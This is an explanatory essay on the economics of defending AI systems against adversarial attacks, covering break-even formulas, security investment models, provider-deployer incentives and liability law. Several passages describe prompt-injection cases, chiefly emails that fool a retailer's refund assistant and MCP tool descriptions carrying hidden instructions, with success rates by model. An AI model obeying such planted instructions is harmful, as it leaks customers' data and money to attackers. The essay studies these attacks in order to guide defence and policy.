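A defence that loses money while thieves keep attacking can therefore save money if it drives them away. The $60 penalty would not deter thieves by itself, because they hardly ever fail against the ordinary model. The retailer would also have to keep using the robust model after the thieves had gone. In the game that Samsinger and colleagues analyse, both sides choose at the same moment, so the retailer cannot commit to this. It would be tempted to go back to the more accurate model, and the thieves would return.

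Attackers who count costs also choose different attacks. *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024) measured accuracy, robustness and computing costs for 300 combinations of three network designs, two ways of training and many variations of four attacks. Using these measurements in a game of this kind, it found that some cheap attacks that researchers had dismissed as irrelevant can be worthwhile, such as a universal perturbation, a single alteration that an attacker adds to every picture. If a successful attack wins a $50 refund, one that costs $15 to compute and works 54% of the time earns about $12 on average, while one that costs a cent and works 30% of the time earns about $15. A buyer who tests only against the strongest known attack may therefore be testing against one that an attacker seeking profit would not use.

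The same study found that a rational defender would hide as much as possible about its system. This secrecy makes sense for a company considering only its own interests, but it worsens the lemons problem because customers cannot check a defence that the seller keeps secret.

### When other people bear the loss

The break-even formula also measures an externality. Suppose a second classifier checks whether someone asking about an order is the customer who placed it. A successful impostor costs the retailer $5 in staff time and costs the people in the order record another $45. The retailer's $c$ is 1, but for everyone together it is 10. With 100,000 requests a year and the same accuracy and attack rate as before, the retailer should give up at most 0.95 points of accuracy for a defence, but the limit for everyone together is 8.7 points.

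A defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by three points lies between the two. Under the generous assumption that it resists attacks as well as it handles ordinary inputs, it would save the retailer $4,600 in staff time and cost it $14,850 in extra ordinary mistakes, a net loss of $10,250. When everyone's losses are counted, the defence would produce a net gain of $31,150. The retailer therefore has a sound financial reason to decline, but it would buy the defence if it had to pay the victims their $45.

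The cost of ordinary mistakes can also fall on other people, and then the retailer buys too much defence. In a modified version of the example, wrongly turning away a customer costs the retailer $1 and the customer $9, while each theft costs the retailer $50. The retailer's $c$ is now 50, and it would give up as much as 31.9 points of accuracy to stop thieves. When the customers' losses are counted too, $c$ is 5 and the limit is 4.6 points. A shop that turns away hundreds of honest customers to prevent a handful of thefts may therefore be protecting its profits at those customers' expense.

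Defence can also move an attack to someone else. In *The Adversarial Discount*, Bono (2026) considers an attacker who looks for the best combination of weak defences and valuable contents. If one shop hardens its assistant, the thief may try the next shop, so part of the first shop's gain is a loss to the second. Bono argues that companies will therefore spend too much on their own protection and too little on sharing attack warnings, which would help them all. The argument is plausible, but he has not derived it formally from his model, which has only one defender.

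### How much to spend in total

The break-even rule judges one defence at a time. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend on security altogether, and their model is still the usual starting point. Let $v$ be the chance that an attempted attack succeeds with the present defences. Let $L$ be the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that anyone attempts one. Extra spending of $I$ dollars lowers the chance of success from $v$ to $S(I,v)$, and the company gains

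$$[\,v-S(I,v)\,]\,L-I$$

It should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

One of the curves they use for $S$ is $v/(\alpha I+1)$, where $\alpha$ measures how productive the spending is. If $L=\$400{,}000$, $v=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.00001$, the expected loss is $200,000, and spending $100,000 would halve it, saving exactly what it cost. The best amount to spend is $41,421, about 21% of the expected loss. That lowers the chance of a successful attack only from 50% to 35%, so a sensible company in this position would knowingly leave most of the risk in place.

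Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of curves relating security spending to the probability of a breach, the best amount to spend never exceeds $1/e$, or about 37%, of the expected loss. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, report that two mathematicians later extended the proof independently. The bound holds whenever each extra dollar removes no larger a proportion of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. For many curves, the best amount is well below the bound.

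The proof also requires that small amounts of spending reduce the expected loss, which is often not true of machine-learning defences. If nothing short of a $60,000 redesign would help, and the redesign would remove an expected loss of $100,000, the company should spend the $60,000, or 60% of the expected loss. Robust training is closer to this case than to the smooth curve because it has a large upfront cost. Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses and assume that the company cares only about average outcomes.

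In their second family of curves, with the same $L$ and $\alpha$, extra spending pays only if $v$ lies between about 12% and 70%. Below that range the system is already safe enough, and above it each dollar lowers the risk too little. An assistant that reads strangers' email, and that a persistent attacker beats 96.7% of the time, could well be above it. But in the model, a company can change only the chance that an attack succeeds. A retailer that caps refunds reduces the loss itself, which may be a better use of its money when $v$ is close to 1.

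A 2015 extension of the model by Gordon, Loeb and others adds the losses of outsiders. As Bono summarises it, the best investment for society is then larger than the best investment for the company. In the example above, if outsiders stood to lose another $400,000, the best amount for society would be $100,000, but the company would have no reason of its own to spend more than $41,421. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, another extension of the model, allows for attacks that move to other targets. It uses legal cases to estimate the harm to outsiders and how much of it the courts make companies pay for.

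Ebel and Mitra add an attacker who can try repeatedly and stops when further attempts are no longer profitable. A defence that fails 1% of the time has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 independent attempts. Ebel and Mitra find that the defender's best level of spending is generally well above what Gordon and Loeb would recommend, and that it can jump abruptly as the system's initial vulnerability changes.

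In this model, attackers make the most attempts against systems of moderate strength. When a breach is worth ten times the cost of an attempt, the attacker plans about 1.4 attempts if each has a 90% chance of success, and 3.7 if each has a 24% chance. A partly effective defence can therefore raise the attack rate $p$ that the buyer used to justify it.

Attackers give up when their chance of success falls below roughly the cost of an attempt divided by the gain. If an email costs a thief one cent and a fraudulent refund brings $180, the threshold is about 1 in 18,000. No known training method makes a language model that reliable. The retailer could deter thieves much more easily by making each attempt cost them more, for instance by accepting refund requests only from accounts with a past purchase.

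### Do most companies need a robust model?

Raff and colleagues conclude that most defences do not pay for themselves. The strongest attacks require full knowledge of the victim's model, and an attacker who has that has usually broken into the company already. Such an attacker could change a patient's medical record directly instead of subtly altering the scan to fool a diagnostic system. Attackers with partial knowledge do worse. In one realistic test they succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% with full knowledge.

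Ordinary precautions can also replace robust training. A company can guard against data poisoning by attaching a cryptographic signature to each training example and its label, so that any later change can be detected. In China, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a tax office's face-recognition check and obtained $77 million through false invoices. Raff and colleagues would have had people register in person and receive a cryptographic key. They still recommend robust models for governments, banks, and companies whose models many others build on, and for products such as antivirus software, which an attacker can take apart on his own computer.

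The attack rates in their argument are their own judgements, supported by eight published cases, most of them from a catalogue kept by the non-profit MITRE. But other evidence from the same period also supports their argument. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes attackers who guess or use simple tricks instead of running the search algorithms that researchers study. It quotes a public remark by the head of AI at the security company Sophos that other attacks already get past detection, so "why prioritize this one?" It also reviews all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% concerned computer vision and 80% used standard test data, which suggests that researchers were mostly studying problems other than those companies faced.

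Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) reached a similar view in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND. They looked at attacks meant to hide objects from American military systems and found many impractical because the attacker would need to know too much.

Language-model agents weaken this argument, because attacking one does not require an algorithm. Real attackers still use simple tactics, and these now work against the model itself. The thieves who took Instagram accounts through Meta's assistant mostly asked it to change an email address. Raff and colleagues excluded cases that relied on human effort alone, such as Twitter users teaching Microsoft's Tay chatbot to write racist messages. That was reasonable in a study of algorithmic attacks, but for agents it leaves out the most likely kind of attack.

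The losses are different too, because an agent can act on what it reads. In the weekend theft, 100 emails cost the retailer $73,000, or $730 per email. If an ordinary wrong reply costs $5, then $c$ is 146. One such theft a year among 1.2 million emails is an attack rate of 1 in 12,000, far below any threshold in Samsinger and colleagues. The formula still gives a break-even loss of 1.1 points of accuracy, because each malicious email is so expensive.

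At that rate the retailer could hardly measure $p$. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of predictions, which works well for the photographs. If 500 random checks find no attack, the attack rate is very probably below 0.6%. For the emails, the retailer would need to check about 36,000 to have a good chance of finding even one attack, and could miss it, because a false claim that a manager approved a refund can look the same as a true one. *Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attacks* (Malik, Muthalagu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to work with such uncertainty. The company gives a range for the likelihood of an attack and another for its cost, and a computer draws thousands of combinations to show the spread of possible losses. This is better than a single guess, but the result depends entirely on the ranges, and nobody yet has reliable figures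 to base them on for agents.

Even when the break-even point is high, a suitable defence may not exist. If a filter wrongly held back 1% of the retailer's email, the mistakes would cost $60,000 a year, and the filter would have to prevent 82% of the expected theft to pay for itself. Attackers who adapt beat some of the best-scoring filters up to half the time. The rule that refunds go only to the card that paid costs much less, and attackers can't get round it by changing their wording. If 2,000 customers a month ask for refunds and 3% of their cards have expired, staff handle 720 extra cases a year, at a cost of $3,600. The rule saves $18,000 each time it prevents a theft like this, so it pays for itself if such a theft would otherwise happen at least once in five years.

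Raff and colleagues advise looking first for a cheaper precaution outside the model. This is good advice for agents, even though their reason for it, that attacks are unlikely, does not apply to them. It works less well for the 2,000 people whose addresses leaked, because the retailer's calculation leaves out their time, worth $40,000. The calculation is different for providers, because one improvement to a model can protect every deployer that uses it.

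### Rewarding the people who do the work

A company may decide that security is worth the money and still not get it, because the developers who would do the extra work seldom gain from it. Rass, Pinzger and colleagues (2026), in *Security Incentivization*, tested whether a reward would help. They divided a software-engineering course at the University of Klagenfurt, with 84 students in 14 teams, into two groups. One group could earn bonus points for reducing security problems, and the other for general code quality.

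Three automatic scanners counted the problems in each team's code, and the researchers divided the count by the number of lines. A team earned its bonus when this figure fell from one stage of the project to the next, and every member received the same amount. Teams that got worse lost nothing. The security group ended with significantly fewer problems per line (coefficient −0.396, $p$ = 0.034), or roughly a third fewer if the coefficient is on the usual log scale. The effect was stronger in the back-end code, which runs on servers, than in the part that users see. Both groups' code grew at a similar rate, so the rewarded teams had not improved their scores by padding the code.

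Although the paper's subtitle mentions micropayments, the students received marks, not money. Professional developers have deadlines and managers who may reward other things, so the effect could be larger or smaller at work. A bigger concern is that the same scanners determined the reward and measured the result. The study shows that teams removed problems that scanners can find, including some general quality faults that do not affect security, but it did not test whether the software was harder to break into.

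This matters only moderately for ordinary code, since scanners recognise many real flaws. A prompt-injection weakness isn't located in a particular line of code, so a company that wanted to reward its developers for resisting such attacks would need another measure. A score on a fixed set of known attacks would be a poor one, because the developers would prepare for that set. The company could instead pay an outside tester for each new attack that succeeds, and pay the developers for each one they then stop. This would cost more, but the developers would find it harder to earn the reward without making the assistant safer.

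## How providers and deployers divide the work of defence

If an outside tester finds an email that fools a retailer's refund assistant, the retailer can add a rule, but it cannot retrain the language model it rents. The provider can retrain the model to resist that email in every shop that uses the model. For example, the provider might spend $300,000 on extra training to prevent an attack that would cost 1,000 shops $2,000 each, or $2 million in total.

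The provider needs only $300 more from each shop to cover the cost. Each shop would gain by paying but would gain more if the other 999 paid instead, because they all use the same model. So the provider has to recover the money through its ordinary prices and may not recover enough.

### Four stages of a market

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how much training a provider and the several competing deployers it serves would each pay for. The deployers could be travel agencies that use the same language model in their chatbots. When a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency, not the provider, bears the loss.

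First, the provider chooses how much safety training to do, which Tsoy measures in training examples. Second, each deployer bargains with the provider over the fee, and the two split whatever the deployer gains from using the model. Third, each deployer decides how many examples of its own to add, perhaps from its private records. Fourth, the deployers compete for customers. Everyone anticipates the later stages, so the game is solved backward from the last stage.

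In the fourth stage, a deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and sells more. Let $S$ be the profit it loses for each dollar added to its cost per unit sold. In the third stage, it therefore chooses its own number of examples, $k$, to make this total as small as possible:

$$\frac{bS}{(k+n^{\rho})^{\beta}}+\lambda k$$

The first term is the profit lost to accidents, which has the same form as one of Gordon and Loeb's curves, and the second is the cost of the deployer's own training. The best choice is

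$$k^*=\max(0,\;k_m-n^{\rho}),\qquad k_m=\left(\frac{\beta b S}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

Here $n$ is the provider's number of examples, counting the model's original safety as one. The exponent $\rho$, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general examples suit the deployer's particular job, so the provider's examples are worth $n^\rho$ of the deployer's own. With only the original safety, accidents cost $b$ per unit sold. The exponent $\beta$ measures how fast accidents fall as training grows, and each example costs the deployer $\lambda$. The deployer's target is $k_m$, the total at which another example would cost more than it saves.

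Let $\beta=1$, so that doubling the total halves the accidents, and let $\lambda=\$1$, $bS=10{,}000$ and $\rho=0.5$. The target is then the square root of 10,000, or 100 examples. Without the provider's help, a deployer buys 100 examples for $100 and still loses $100 to accidents. If the provider trains on 2,500 examples, they are worth 50 of each deployer's own. Each deployer then cuts its own training to 50 examples, which saves it $50 but leaves the total at 100, so its customers are no safer.

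A larger penalty does make them safer. If $b$ quadruples, $bS$ becomes 40,000 and the target doubles to 200. The provider still contributes 50, and each deployer now buys 150.

### Why the provider stops too soon

Suppose the provider serves 200 such deployers, pays $1 per example and gets half of each deployer's gain as a fixed fee. Training on 2,500 examples costs it $2,500 and saves each deployer $50. It collects $25 from each, or $5,000 in total, for a profit of $2,500, which is the most it can make from any amount of training.

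The industry as a whole would be better off if the provider trained on 10,000 examples. These would be worth 100 to each deployer, so the deployers could stop training, and total spending on training would fall from $12,500 to $10,000 with the same protection. But the provider would collect only $10,000 in extra fees, exactly what it had spent. Each deployer would gain another $25, so a payment of $12.50 from each would fully compensate the provider. The deployers don't pay this because each one bargains alone, after the provider has finished training. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem.

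In this example, the provider's underinvestment wastes money but doesn't reduce safety, because the deployers compensate for it. This no longer holds with more than 400 deployers, if $bS$ stays the same for each. With 2,000, the provider would choose about 29,000 examples, worth 171 to each deployer, and the deployers would add nothing. Anything that then reduces the provider's share of the gains also makes every product less safe.

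Competition gives each deployer a reason to train more, because a deployer with fewer accidents takes customers from its rivals. The industry as a whole gains nothing when customers switch, so deployers train more than would maximise their joint profit. With ten rivals whose products score 0.5 for similarity, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), they choose a target twice the one that maximises joint profit. But competition also lowers profits, which leaves each deployer less to protect. Adding rivals lowers the target, while making products more alike lowers it at first and then raises it.

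The form of the fee also affects how much the provider does to make its model safer. A fee per token raises the cost of serving each extra customer, which puts the deployer at a disadvantage against its rivals. With 200 deployers and the same similarity, a dollar paid this way costs a deployer about $1.33 in profit, so it will agree to pay less. The provider then trains on only about 1,420 examples, compared with 2,500 under the fixed fee. Tsoy's fixed-fee contract still charges for computing, but at cost. Most businesses that rent a model, including the retailer, pay by the token, so this pricing probably weakens the provider's incentive to make models safer.

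### What regulation changes

The formulas also show what different policies would do to the 200 deployers on fixed fees.

| Policy | Provider's examples | Their worth to each deployer | Examples each deployer adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,500 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Provider must use at least 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Deployers must reach a total of 150 | 2,500 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
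| Fines quadruple the cost of accidents | 2,500 | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Subsidy pays half of deployers' training | 625 | 25 | 116 | 141 |
| Subsidy pays half of provider's training | 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

A minimum standard for deployers has no effect if it is below the 100 they already reach. A standard of 150 costs each deployer $50 more in training and saves it $33 in accident costs, and the provider shares the net loss of $17 through a lower fee. Stricter standards and larger fines also reduce profits, so deployers may give up on the technology or the provider may leave the market. Subsidies avoid this but cost public money. In this example, subsidising the provider would only save the industry money, although with thousands of deployers it would raise the total. Tsoy suggests funding part of such a subsidy with a tax on the companies that benefit, so that they contribute to the training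 they fail to buy together.

In this analysis, only an added penalty gives either side a new reason to invest. Moving an existing loss from the deployer to the provider has no effect, because the provider raises its fee to match. This assumes the two sides can bargain over the fee and the deployer's training together, which a small deployer paying the list price cannot do.

### When a weak standard makes a product less safe

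Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) reach a more worrying result in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. They model one provider and one deployer, who share the revenue from a product that earns more the safer it is. The provider sets an initial level of safety, and the deployer then raises it. Each pays the square of the amount of safety it adds, so adding twice as much costs four times as much.

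With equal shares and every other constant set to 1, the provider raises safety to 0.25 and the deployer raises it to 0.50. Now suppose a regulator requires the deployer to reach 0.49, slightly below the product's current safety. The deployer must reach 0.49 from any starting point or leave the market, so the provider can leave all the work to the deployer. The deployer's profit then falls from 0.19 to 0.005, which is still better than leaving. The provider's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.245, and safety falls to 0.49.

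That fall is tiny, but the same equations give a larger one for lower standards when the two sides share revenue equally. Any standard between 0.375 and 0.50 then lowers safety to the level of the standard, so one just above 0.375 reduces safety by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that some standard lowers safety whenever both sides receive part of the revenue.

Tsoy's deployers aim for a total, so when the provider does less, they already fill any gap up to 100, and a standard below 100 gives the provider no new opportunity. The deployer in the other analysis instead adds 0.25 from any starting point, because each unit of safety earns the same revenue and the cost depends only on the size of its own step. Without a standard, a provider that did nothing would end up with a product at 0.25 and half the revenue, a threat that the standard removes.

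Laufer and colleagues also assume that the two sides agree on their shares before either invests, so the provider keeps its share however little it does. But in Tsoy's game the fee comes after the provider trains its model, and a provider that does less earns less.

A small company that adds the same few rules to any model it rents behaves more like the deployer in Laufer and colleagues' analysis, while a bank with its own machine-learning team may behave more like the deployer in Tsoy's. Both analyses assume that the deployer can see how safe the model is, so they leave out the lemons problem.

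Standards for both sides work better. With the same constants, requiring the provider to reach 0.5 and the deployer to reach 1.0 doubles safety and raises each side's profit from 0.19 to 0.25. Each side can rely on the other to do its part, and Laufer and colleagues suggest this is one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

### What the formulas leave out

In Tsoy's game, safety includes avoiding toxic language and bad advice as well as resisting attacks. Toxic language and bad advice may well become rarer with more training, as the formula implies. But an adaptive attacker looks for whatever the training missed, so doubling the number of known attacks in a model's training might not come close to halving the losses from attacks.

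The formula also treats accidents as a steady cost that grows with use, but one successful attack can hit many deployers at once. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that even models developed by different companies may share weaknesses.

Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which would require a regulator to know how likely each product is to cause an accident. A real regulator would probably rely on a test, and companies would train their models to pass it.

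The main measure of welfare adds up company profits and the value consumers get from what they buy, but leaves out the harm accidents do to consumers. By that measure, deployers train too much when there are more than seven rivals at a similarity of 0.5. When an appendix adds this harm, the best amount of training rises if training can prevent most of the harm, but may fall otherwise. It may fall because safer products are cheaper to run, so people use them more, and more use brings more of the accidents that training cannot prevent.

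The game also leaves out the timing of releases. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. They do not measure how strong this pressure is, but Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 with an unfinished biology filter is a clear example. That filter was too broad, but a company in a hurry could just as easily release one that is too narrow.

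Tsoy argues that rival providers would lower fees without changing how much each provider trains, because an alternative supplier changes the price a deployer will accept but not the value of extra training. The cost of delay weakens this argument. Suppose sales lost to delay double the provider's real cost per example. The provider would then train on 625 examples, worth 25 to each deployer instead of 50, and deployers with a target of 100 would raise their own training from 50 to 75. A small shop with a target of 10, which had relied entirely on the provider's training, would have half the protection and twice the accidents, but buying training still would not be worthwhile. This effect does not appear in Tsoy's main results because Tsoy assumes there that all deployers are alike.

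### When a flaw lies between the model and the product

Some flaws arise from the model and the product together. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting a language model to outside tools. The model reads a written description of each tool, and an attacker can publish a tool with hidden instructions in its description, for example to send out a private file. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tried 45 such attacks on 18 models. They ran each model through eleven of the software kits that deployers use to build agents, and also through a direct connection with no kit.

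The attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time overall. The success rate varied widely by model, from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro. The choice of kit usually made little difference. The rate was between 23.4% and 26.1% for eight of the kits, and 25.3% for the direct connection. One kit did worse, and two did better by accident, one of them because it refuses to load two tools with the same name. None of the twelve set-ups contained a deliberate defence against this attack.

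This supports the idea that the provider's training supplies much of the defence for everyone who builds on its model, at least against known attacks. The 45 attacks were based on published techniques, so some models may have been trained on similar ones. The researchers also didn't check whether each model could do the legitimate task, and a model that is bad at using tools can look secure.

The kits could offer more protection. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a simple scanner that looks for suspicious wording in tool descriptions. It rejected 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. The scanner is useful, but it would presumably miss more attacks if the attackers knew about it.

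Researchers reported five flaws to four organisations that maintain software that connects models to tools, and the organisations rejected all five reports. The maintainers of MCP's own software said the application using the tools should review what the model does with them. LangChain, which makes the most widely used kit, replied that its library was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft and the German company deepset said users should connect only tools they trust. This last answer is reasonable, since people who install untrusted programs also take a risk. But a small deployer may have no way to judge a tool, and no provider in the study guarantees that its model will resist these attacks.

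Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, an opinion piece from a security company, describes similar replies from AI vendors, who called prompt injection and several other problems out of scope. It proposes adopting cloud companies' rule that the cloud company secures its machines and the customer secures what it runs on them. For an agent like the refund assistant, the provider would be responsible for the model and its safeguards, and the retailer for the system's design and the data it can reach. This would settle many cases, such as a retailer letting the assistant read every order ever placed. Responsibility would still be unclear when a stranger's email fools the model, because that failure involves both the model's safeguards and the retailer's decision to let it act on email.

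Companies do fix flaws when the job clearly belongs to them, though not always. *Whisper Leak* (2025) showed that someone watching encrypted traffic could guess the subject of a chatbot conversation from the size and timing of the data packets. Deployers can do little about this, so the researchers told 28 providers in June 2025. By November, OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft had put defences in place, while others had declined or never replied.

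Deployers can sometimes limit the damage before anyone fixes the cause. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) studies attacks that make an application reveal its developer's hidden instructions. The researchers contacted 368 developers, many of whom had assumed that nobody else could read those instructions. The instructions for one popular travel-planning application contained the password-like key to its mapping service, and the developer cancelled the key. The platforms hosting these applications had acknowledged the problem but had not yet told the researchers how they would fix it.

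### Models that anyone can download

Everything so far assumes that the deployer rents the model from a provider who can update it. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the parameters, and anyone can download, run and change the model without paying a fee or signing up for updates. In Tsoy's formula, the deployer then gets no help beyond the model's original safety. A deployer with a target of 100 buys 99 examples of its own, compared with 50 when it rented. The small shop with a target of 10 buys nine, and its total falls from 50 to 10.

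Some developers do train open models to resist attacks. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, attacks succeeded 4.1% of the time against Google's open Gemma 3 and 38.1% of the time against OpenAI's open model, about three times the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The difference may partly reflect how well each model uses tools. But the developer of an open model charges no fee that it could raise for making the model safer, so it needs other reasons to do so, such as its reputation or the other products it sells.

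Flaws in open models are also harder to repair. Bengio and colleagues point out that the developer cannot recall a published model or make anyone install a corrected version, and that deployers inherit its flaws. Websites that distribute models can remove a dangerous one, but copies remain on other people's computers. Attackers can also study an open model for as long as they like, and what they learn may help them attack similar closed models. But outside researchers can examine an open model too, and a deployer with enough skill can repair its own copy without waiting for the provider. The deployer can also keep its customers' data on its own machines. The kitchen-equipment retailer probably lacks the skill to make repairs, and would do better to rent the open model from a cloud company that agrees to install updates.

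The law can influence whether developers publish their models. The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but the definition of open source remains unclear. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, analyse how a developer responds when a regulator changes the definition or the penalty for failing to meet it. The model's existing capability determines whether the definition or the penalty has more effect on the developer's decision, so the same rule may affect weak and strong models quite differently.

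A deployer that downloads a model takes on security work that a provider would otherwise do, often without a contract that says so. If someone alters the model and it harms a customer, the developer can say that the model is no longer the one it released. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear who should be accountable in such a case.

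## How liability law could move the cost

Liability law, not contracts, determines what the retailer or the provider owes to outsiders such as the customer's sister, whose address the refund assistant sent to a thief. Because such people could bring claims, both companies also have a reason to prevent losses that would otherwise fall on others.

### Negligence and the Hand test

Under the law of negligence, someone who causes harm pays for it only if they failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a test of reasonable care in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. He compared the burden of a precaution, $B$, with the probability of an accident, $P$, multiplied by the loss it would cause, $L$. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

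$$B < PL$$

Courts seldom have real figures to put into the formula, but the retailer's weekend theft shows how it works. Suppose such a theft happens once in four years. The retailer could let the assistant email people only about their own orders, and paying staff to answer the other questions would cost $15,000 a year. This limit would have prevented the leak. For simplicity, assume it would also have prevented all the resulting costs, which were $25,000 for the investigation, $30,000 in lost profit and $40,000 of other people's time.

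If nobody can sue, the retailer counts only its own $55,000 loss. Its expected loss is a quarter of that, $13,750 a year, which is less than the limit costs, so it doesn't buy the limit. The Hand test also counts the $40,000 that other people lose. That raises the expected loss to $23,750 a year, more than the limit costs, so the retailer is negligent if it leaves the limit out. A retailer that expected to pay its victims in full would therefore buy the limit.

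Legal scholars disagree about whether a company's own losses belong in this sum. A court that counted only the harm to others would get $10,000 a year and excuse the retailer.

The test is harder to apply to a provider. A court can easily see whether an assistant had permission to email order records, but to decide whether a provider should have tested its model for another month, it would have to know what that testing would have found. Comparisons between models help a little, since a provider whose model did as badly as the worst one in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests would need to explain the poor result.

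### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Many legal systems apply this rule to blasting and to keeping wild animals, and a version of it to defective products.

A retailer that had to pay $40,000 for every such leak would buy the email limit, just as it would under a negligence rule that worked perfectly. But the company, rather than the court, would compare the cost of the limit with the cost of the leaks. This is an advantage with a model provider, which knows far more about its own testing than any judge could find out. A strictly liable provider also pays for the attacks that reasonable care doesn't stop, so if letting its model issue refunds causes more harm than the feature earns, it has a reason to withdraw the feature. Under a negligence rule, a careful provider pays nothing for those attacks, however many shops use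 the feature.

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues that liability rewards companies for finding and fixing risks before release. But liability can also weaken everyone else's incentive to prevent losses. If the provider had to repay the whole $113,000, including the retailer's own losses, the retailer would have no reason to spend $3,600 a year on sending refunds only to the card used for the purchase. Strict liability laws usually address this by reducing the compensation paid to careless claimants.

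### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. In the weekend theft, the retailer, the provider and the customers could each have prevented part of the loss. The figures below are invented, except for the cost of the first precaution, which comes from the earlier example. Each row assumes that the other parties take no precautions.

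| Who acts | Precaution | Yearly cost per shop | Expected yearly loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Refund only the card that paid | $3,600 | $4,500 |
| Retailer | Email people only about their own orders | $15,000 | $23,750 |
| Provider | Train the model against such emails | $300 | $5,650 if this stops a fifth of thefts, $14,125 if it stops half |
| Customers | Check at once for refunds they didn't request | $33,300 | $2,250 |

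The provider's cost is $300,000 a year, spread over 1,000 shops. The customers' cost assumes that 50,000 people each spend two minutes a year checking, that an hour of their time is worth $20, and that their prompt complaints would halve the stolen refunds. On these assumptions, customers are the wrong people to rely on.

The choice between the two companies depends on how well training works. If training stops a fifth of thefts, it is cheapest for the retailer to take both of its precautions, which cost $18,600 a year and prevent the whole loss. If training stops half, it is cheapest for the provider to train the model and the retailer to do nothing, which costs $14,425 including the thefts that still happen. Nobody can give a court a reliable figure for the share it stops, because attackers change their methods after each round of training.

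The two companies in Tsoy's analysis can adjust the fee to match, which would limit the harm from a mistake here. But a small shop can't bargain, and the sister isn't part of the negotiation.

### Why a good claim can still fail

In the example, each of the 2,000 people whose records leaked lost about $20 of time, too little for anyone to sue alone. The retailer buys the email limit only if it expects to pay victims at least $1,250 a year, or $5,000 per theft. Payments reach that amount only if at least 250 victims recover their $20, which would take a class action.

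Proof is another obstacle. If a scammer rings the sister a month after the leak, he may have got her number from one of many other companies. Even if he got it from the retailer, she would still have to show whose failure let it out. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that blame is hard to divide partly because an AI system involves a web of developers, data suppliers, deployers and users. Re-running the attack may not settle the question, because a language model can respond differently to the same email.

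The thief is the direct wrongdoer but is usually impossible to find. Companies can argue that his crime, not their carelessness, caused the loss. Courts tend to reject this argument when the crime was foreseeable, and by 2026 a company would struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen prompt injection.

Some firms could not pay the damages if they lost in court. Suppose a software company with $100,000 in assets supplies the assistant to 300 shops, and an email that fools one shop's assistant fools them all. If this has a 5% chance of happening each year and would cost outsiders $12 million, the expected harm is $600,000 a year. But the company can lose no more than its assets, so its own expected loss is $5,000 a year, and it would refuse to spend $20,000 on a complete fix. Letting victims also claim from the model's provider would avoid this problem, although the provider might then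 stop selling to small companies.

Liability could also keep useful products off the market. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group that favours strict liability, calls this the strongest argument against it, but replies that the rule only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. The reply is good but incomplete, because developers don't collect all the benefits of their products. Suppose an assistant provides $10 million a year in total benefits, of which the provider keeps $2 million as profit, and attacks cost outsiders $3 million a year. If the provider had to pay that $3 million, it would withdraw the product unless it could bring in at least $1 million more a year by raising prices. Withdrawing it would leave society $7 million a year worse off.

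A developer that publishes a model for free cannot raise its price to cover liability, so even modest liability is a reason not to publish. A law could instead place liability on whoever sells a product built on the model, since the seller can pass the cost on to customers.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) compares liability with immunity for companies that accept outside audits and disclose their practices. Immunity would reduce companies' fear that candid disclosures will become evidence in court. But people harmed by an audited company could no longer sue it, so the audit would have to replace the incentive that the threat of lawsuits provided.

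### What the European directive changes

European countries have had strict liability for defective goods since a 1985 directive. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces it and makes clear that software counts as a product, including software that runs in the cloud. The new rules apply from 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*. Products that reached the market earlier stay under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies them.

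The directive treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. A rented model inside a larger product is a component, and if it is defective, a victim can claim the full amount from either the model's maker or the product's maker. A retailer that builds its own assistant may count as a manufacturer too, because the definition includes companies that develop a product for their own use.

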